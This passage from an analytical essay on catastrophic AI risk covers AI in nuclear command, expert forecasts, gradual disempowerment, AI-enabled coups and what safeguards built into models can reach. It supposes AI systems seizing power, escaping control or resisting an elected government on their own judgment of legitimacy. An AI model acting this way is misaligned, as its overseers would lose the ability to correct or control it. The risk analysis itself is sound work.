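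Jedlička makes the same objection to Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating harms, in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights weaken society until it collapses. Jedlička argues that in both scenarios, public resistance could change the course of events well before the end.

This makes a smooth decline less likely but doesn't make the future safe. Jedlička expects that the mere prospect of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social rupture, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a healthy bank. Mass resistance might lead to better laws, or it might lead to violent conflict and give a government an excuse to crack down.

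### War and nuclear command

Wars between humans fall outside the three domains even when AI helps cause them. The Frontier Model Forum's weapons category includes nuclear threats, but it focuses mainly on people who might use a model to acquire a weapon, not governments that already have large arsenals.

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes three ways AI could weaken it. Autonomous weapons could destroy a country's command centres or nuclear weapons before it can respond. AI could analyse intelligence well enough to locate missiles and submarines, making a first strike less risky for the attacker. Armed forces that rely on AI for decisions might escalate a conflict more readily. A country might also attack a rival to stop it from winning the race to build advanced AI.

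*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that faster, more automated warfare would give leaders less time to think in a crisis, and governments might respond by delegating launch decisions to AI. Assurances from several nations seem to make this less likely, though it is less clear that every nuclear power would refrain.

AI could also reduce the danger. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that it was a computer error and did not report the warning to his superiors. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) recounts the case and notes that AI might make early warning more accurate, with fewer false alarms and missed attacks. A more accurate system might not have raised the false alarm in 1983, although an automatic response to it might have left Petrov no chance to question the warning.

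*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) examines how smaller wars could draw in the great powers, and judges that AI is "somewhat likely" to make this more probable because disinformation could interfere with crisis communication. It concedes that AI may help crisis management as much as it harms it, and that the great powers stepped back from many confrontations during the Cold War. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises an expert roundtable on the dangers of AI in nuclear command systems and ways AI could make nuclear war less likely. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is more sceptical, and traces the fear of AI starting a war to film and television.

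Forecasts of how much governments will use AI in nuclear command are old and uncertain. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) asked a team of experienced forecasters whether a neural network would be an essential part of the American or Chinese nuclear command system by 2028. The answer had to be public by 2038. The median forecasts were 20% for the United States and 15% for China.

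These figures are lower because adoption might stay secret. One forecaster gave a 70% chance that China would adopt the technology but only a 15% chance that the public would find out, for a combined probability of about 10%. The question also covered modest uses such as cleaning up a noisy signal, so a yes answer would not mean that AI was deciding whether to launch.

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* is the best published basis for a numerical estimate. In this survey, the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. Respondents weren't asked how much of this risk comes from AI, but they did estimate how much six policies would reduce it, including an "AI risk assessment". The median expert thought that policy would cut the risk by 20%, and the median superforecaster thought 7%.

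In absolute terms, the median reduction was 0.5 percentage points for experts and 0.04 for superforecasters. The expert figure is lower than the 1 point you would get by taking 20% of 5%, because the experts who expected the largest cuts were not necessarily those who saw the highest risk. If the policy works only by reducing dangers from AI, these figures indicate how much AI-related risk one policy could remove, and the full AI-related risk would be larger.

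A 0.5% chance of at least 10 million deaths comes to 50,000 expected deaths, or about 2,400 a year over the 21 years to 2045. Many nuclear wars above that threshold would kill far more than 10 million people.

| Average deaths in such a war | Expected deaths a year, from the experts' 0.5 points | Expected deaths a year, from the superforecasters' 0.04 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2,400 | 190 |
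| 100 million | 24,000 | 1,900 |
| 1 billion | 240,000 | 19,000 |

Using a model of bioterrorism, Righetti estimated that AI would add 12,000 deaths a year, or perhaps nearer 50,000 if the average is the right measure. The comparison is very rough because Righetti assumed a large advance in what AI can do for novices, while the nuclear forecasters may have imagined many different futures. Some of them may also have thought that countries willing to assess AI risks together would be getting on better anyway. Still, the added risk of war from AI appears comparable in size to the risk from one of the three domains, unless the superforecasters are right and the typical war is near the bottom of the range.

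The same survey gives some reason to doubt one of the proposed routes. The median participant would not change their forecast of nuclear catastrophe if ballistic missile submarines became easier to detect, although a country that could find its enemy's submarines would have less reason to fear retaliation if it struck first.

### When a definition changes the answer

A common reply to the argument about gradual disempowerment is that loss of control already covers it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, lists the scenario under "gradual loss of control". In its version, AI displaces human workers until people can't afford what they need to survive.

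Whether gradual disempowerment counts as loss of control depends on which part of the definition an analyst stresses. In gradual disempowerment, people can no longer correct or stop the overall course of events, but each AI system may be doing exactly what its owner wants. Bengio and colleagues list loss of control and risks to human autonomy separately.

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose catastrophic AI risk comes to 15 points, with no overlaps.

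| Hazard | Points |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 3 |
| Cyberattacks | 1 |
| AI systems that seize power or escape control | 4 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 2 |
| AI-enabled coups | 2 |
| War that AI makes likelier or worse | 2 |
| Everything else | 1 |

The concentration share can then be almost anything above a half.

| What counts as the three domains | Points | Concentration share |
|---|---|---|
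| The first three rows only | 8 | 53% |
| Gradual disempowerment as well | 10 | 67% |
| Coups too, as loss of control by the public | 12 | 80% |
| Half of the war risk too, for wars that begin with a cyberattack or an AI error | 13 | 87% |

The underlying probabilities are the same in every row.

The wider definition makes the first part of the three-domain claim easier to defend but weakens the second part, about safeguards. Suppose that filters, monitoring and containment remove 60% of the risk in the first three rows and none of the risk in the others. They remove 4.8 points under any definition, which is 60% of the risk in the three domains on the narrow definition but only 37% on the widest. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* concludes that much of the work on the gradual version would have to happen downstream, by managing how society adopts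 AI and ensuring that people's needs are met.

So anyone who counts gradual disempowerment as loss of control should also count the measures that would address it. It would be misleading to include gradual disempowerment when arguing that risk is concentrated in the three domains but exclude it when arguing that existing safeguards work.

### A few missing hazards or a great many small ones

In the invented example, the long tail on the narrow definition accounts for 7 of the 15 points, but only one of those comes from small hazards. A list of six hazards would therefore cover 93% of the risk. The three-domain list is badly incomplete in this example, but a short list would still be enough.

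The evidence partly supports the view that major risks lie outside the three domains. Experts in the Delphi study gave power centralisation the third-highest chance of a catastrophe, and respondents to the 2020 survey rated war about as likely as each of the other named scenarios. As researchers describe more of what those respondents put under "other", they can replace that vague category with a list of specific risks.

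Manipulation and infrastructure failure are harder to classify. The Delphi experts' 12.8% for false information and forecasters' concern about infrastructure errors don't show that either hazard would do global harm on its own. Manipulation may matter more as part of a coup or a slide into war, and giving it a separate row would then count some of the same harm twice.

The coup and war scenarios also overlap with risks in the three domains. If a group used AI systems to seize a country, the systems might pursue goals of their own, and nobody would be left to stop them. A race between countries could increase the danger of war and also lead companies to release unsafe models. Because of these overlaps, including risks outside the three domains adds less to the total, but work on those risks could also reduce some of the risk within the domains.

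A longer list can't include everything, since nobody can name Ord's unforeseen risks in advance. But most of the hazards in this dispute are already known, and governments can prepare for a coup or a nuclear crisis without preparing for every possible disaster.

### What a safeguard inside a model can reach

Safeguards built into a model are more promising against coups than against the other two risks. A company can train its models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, much as armed forces teach soldiers to refuse unlawful orders. If AI systems replace soldiers and officials, this training would restore some of the resistance those people used to provide.

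However, the people most able to stage such a coup may also control the training. A company's leaders could remove the refusals or add an exception for themselves, and a government could demand a model without the refusals. Davidson and colleagues therefore combine rules for models with outside audits and several suppliers. Such refusals can also conflict with preventing loss of control, because a model that can resist a dictator by judging whether its government's orders are legitimate could also resist an elected government for bad reasons.

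Companies could refuse to let anyone use their models in nuclear command, but a state with its own AI developers wouldn't need their permission. Most of the measures that experts favoured in the nuclear survey didn't involve AI models. The median expert thought a secure communications network between the leaders of nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of catastrophe by 25%, more than any other policy, and gave it a 15% chance of adoption. Such a network would help whether the crisis began with an AI error, a cyberattack or a border clash.

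Filters that block harmful requests can do almost nothing about gradual disempowerment, because it doesn't require any. Truthfulness may be the most useful trait a developer can build into an AI assistant, since Davidson's optimism depends on leaders and citizens having assistants that tell them when they are losing influence. But competition may favour assistants that flatter their users, and people who understand the problem will still need laws on tax, ownership and political power to do anything about it.

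### Why the tail might still be small

It is hard to kill a large part of humanity, because a harm usually weakens as it spreads and people flee, repair the damage or change their behaviour. Killing on that scale takes something like a pathogen that copies itself, an arsenal large enough to destroy many cities, a collapse in food production, or an intelligent opponent that adapts when people resist. Most hazards on the longer lists have no such mechanism, and could kill hundreds of millions of people only by triggering one.

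If catastrophe means mass death, this is a strong reason to expect a small tail. It also suggests using safeguards that work against many routes to the same harm, such as vaccines and a communications network between leaders.

But a list based on these mechanisms would differ from the three domains. It would include nuclear war, and cyberattacks would probably appear only as a route to something else. The argument also doesn't apply to permanent dictatorship or a permanent loss of human influence, neither of which has to kill many people.

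The other argument for a low chance of catastrophe is that slow harms leave time to respond. Davidson argues that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can be postponed because people will understand the problem better once it begins, they will have powerful AI to help them, and almost everyone will have a reason to fix it. A coup or an AI takeover, by contrast, might come without warning.

How far this helps depends on whether people keep the ability to respond. If society has a 10% chance each year of noticing the problem and reversing it, the chance that it does so within 20 years is 88%, and given enough time it is nearly certain to succeed. But if people lose influence as they wait, so that the yearly chance shrinks by a tenth each year, the chance of a reversal within 20 years falls to 60%, and there is a 36% chance that it never comes.

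Climate change and the decline of many democracies show that people can watch a slow problem for decades without solving it, though they have also phased out leaded petrol and most of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Waiting is reasonable for a problem that remains fixable, but for gradual disempowerment it would be safer to decide in advance which signs of lost influence would justify acting. Examples include officials who can no longer overrule the AI systems that advise them and a falling share of income going to ordinary people. Governments could track these signs now at little cost, while voters can still make them respond.
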